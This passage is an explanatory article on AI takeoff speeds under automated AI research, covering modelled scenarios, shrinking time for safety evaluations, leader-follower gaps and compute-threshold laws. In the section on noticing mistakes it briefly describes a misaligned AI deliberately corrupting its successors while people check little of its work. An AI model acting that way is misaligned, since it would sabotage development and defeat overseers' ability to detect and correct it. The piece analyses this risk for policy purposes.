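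In the first scenario, the return is 2.4 and improvements work equally well at any scale. In the second, the return is 0.6. In the third, the return is again 2.4, but all improvements depend on scale, so software can add only as much as the chips do. The table also includes an intermediate case in which half of each gain works without larger training runs. In that case, the first doubling takes twice as long and the return falls to 1.2.

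| Scenario | Progress in the first year, in years at the recent pace | Time for three years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| High return, gains at any scale | Far more than 3 | 3 months |
| Return below 1, gains at any scale | 1.8 | 2.6 years |
| High return, half of each gain scale-dependent | 3.1 | 1 year |
| High return, all gains scale-dependent | 0.5 | 6 years |

The result for the first scenario is too fast, because by the end each doubling takes less than a day and no company can train a model that quickly. Forethought tested a version in which developers use part of their gains to shorten training, and its probabilities barely changed. Training time matters more if developers can't shorten it. If AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model arrives, and ideas keep getting harder to find in between, three years' worth of progress still happens quickly,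 but it takes about six and a half months instead of three months.

If the return is below 1, automated AI research starts with a burst of progress and then slows. After about a year and a half, software improves no faster than it did when people did the research. Over the whole period, progress is only slightly faster than in recent years.

If all gains depend on scale, the speed of the AI researchers makes no difference, and progress is half as fast as before because the supply of chips is growing half as fast. This extreme case looks unlikely, since models improved quickly in 2025 and 2026 without much larger training runs. The intermediate case is more plausible, and it still produces three years of progress in one year.

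The return to research isn't enough to predict takeoff speed. Two companies with the same return of 2.4 could take three months or six years to make the same progress, depending on whether their improvements work without larger training runs.

### Less time to notice and correct mistakes

A faster takeoff gives people less time to notice that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and to correct it before it helps build the next one. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If progress were three times as fast, models would advance as much during such an assessment as they now do in almost eight months. At ten times the pace, they would advance as much as they now do in more than two years. By the time the evaluators reached their conclusions, the company would already have replaced the systems they assessed.

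Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would leave fewer models of intermediate ability, whose harms could serve as a warning. A single misaligned AI might also deliberately corrupt all its successors. This danger is greatest when AI systems do most of the research and people check little of it.

AI could speed up safety research too, since agents can run some of the experiments. But Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, a company's deliberations, or society's ability to understand and respond.

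*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall than fast takeoff, but has dangers of its own. AI would bring large economic and social changes long before it became superhuman, so people might face the most dangerous systems in an already unstable world. Several developers might also have very powerful AI at the same time, and a safe system would then have to compete successfully against unsafe ones.

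### The gap between leader and follower

If the leading company is three months ahead of a rival, its lead at the recent pace is three months' worth of progress. If progress were ten times faster, the same three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the recent pace, and the leader's AI would be much more capable than the rival's. Ord thinks this would make it more likely that one company or country ends up with overwhelming power.

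Algorithmic improvements can allow a fast takeoff because they can be adopted without building new data centres, and for the same reason they can help rivals catch up. An engineer who changes employers can take along the idea for a new update rule. Rivals can also train on a leader's outputs, which is one reason catch-up progress has been so fast. How long a lead lasts therefore depends partly on secrecy, and Anthropic's redactions show that companies already treat the relevant information as valuable.

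A rival that copies a better algorithm still needs the chips to use it. Improvements that work only in large training runs mainly benefit the few companies with the most compute, while those that work at any scale let many more developers follow, including ones with no interest in safety. Epoch AI points out that if software keeps improving quickly, novices might be able to train a model that helps with making biological weapons soon after leading companies first reach that capability.

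### Laws based on training compute

Software progress also weakens laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶. These thresholds are useful because developers can estimate compute before training begins, but as algorithms improve, a given amount of compute produces increasingly capable models.

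Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until it takes 10²⁵ operations | Time until it takes 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1,000-fold, as in a takeoff with three years of progress in one | 4 months | 1 year |

The table assumes that savings are the same at every scale. Scale-dependent improvements would save less in small training runs, so the limits would stay meaningful for longer. Improvements that work at any scale would produce the fastest takeoff and undermine these laws the most.

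According to Kaplan, even some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ operations. A rule that applied only to models above this figure would have missed them, although the law may still cover a company because of a larger model. The European Commission can also designate a model below its own limit as a systemic risk.

Lowering the limits every year would keep up with steady progress but not with a sudden acceleration, and the limits would cover more and more harmless models. Lawmakers could instead limit measured capability. Ord lists possible restrictions, including a maximum monthly increase in capability and compulsory pauses at certain levels. These require a reliable measure, and he warns that noisy measurements may not show which side of a critical threshold a company is on. He also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times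 for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would show whether the loop was getting shorter.
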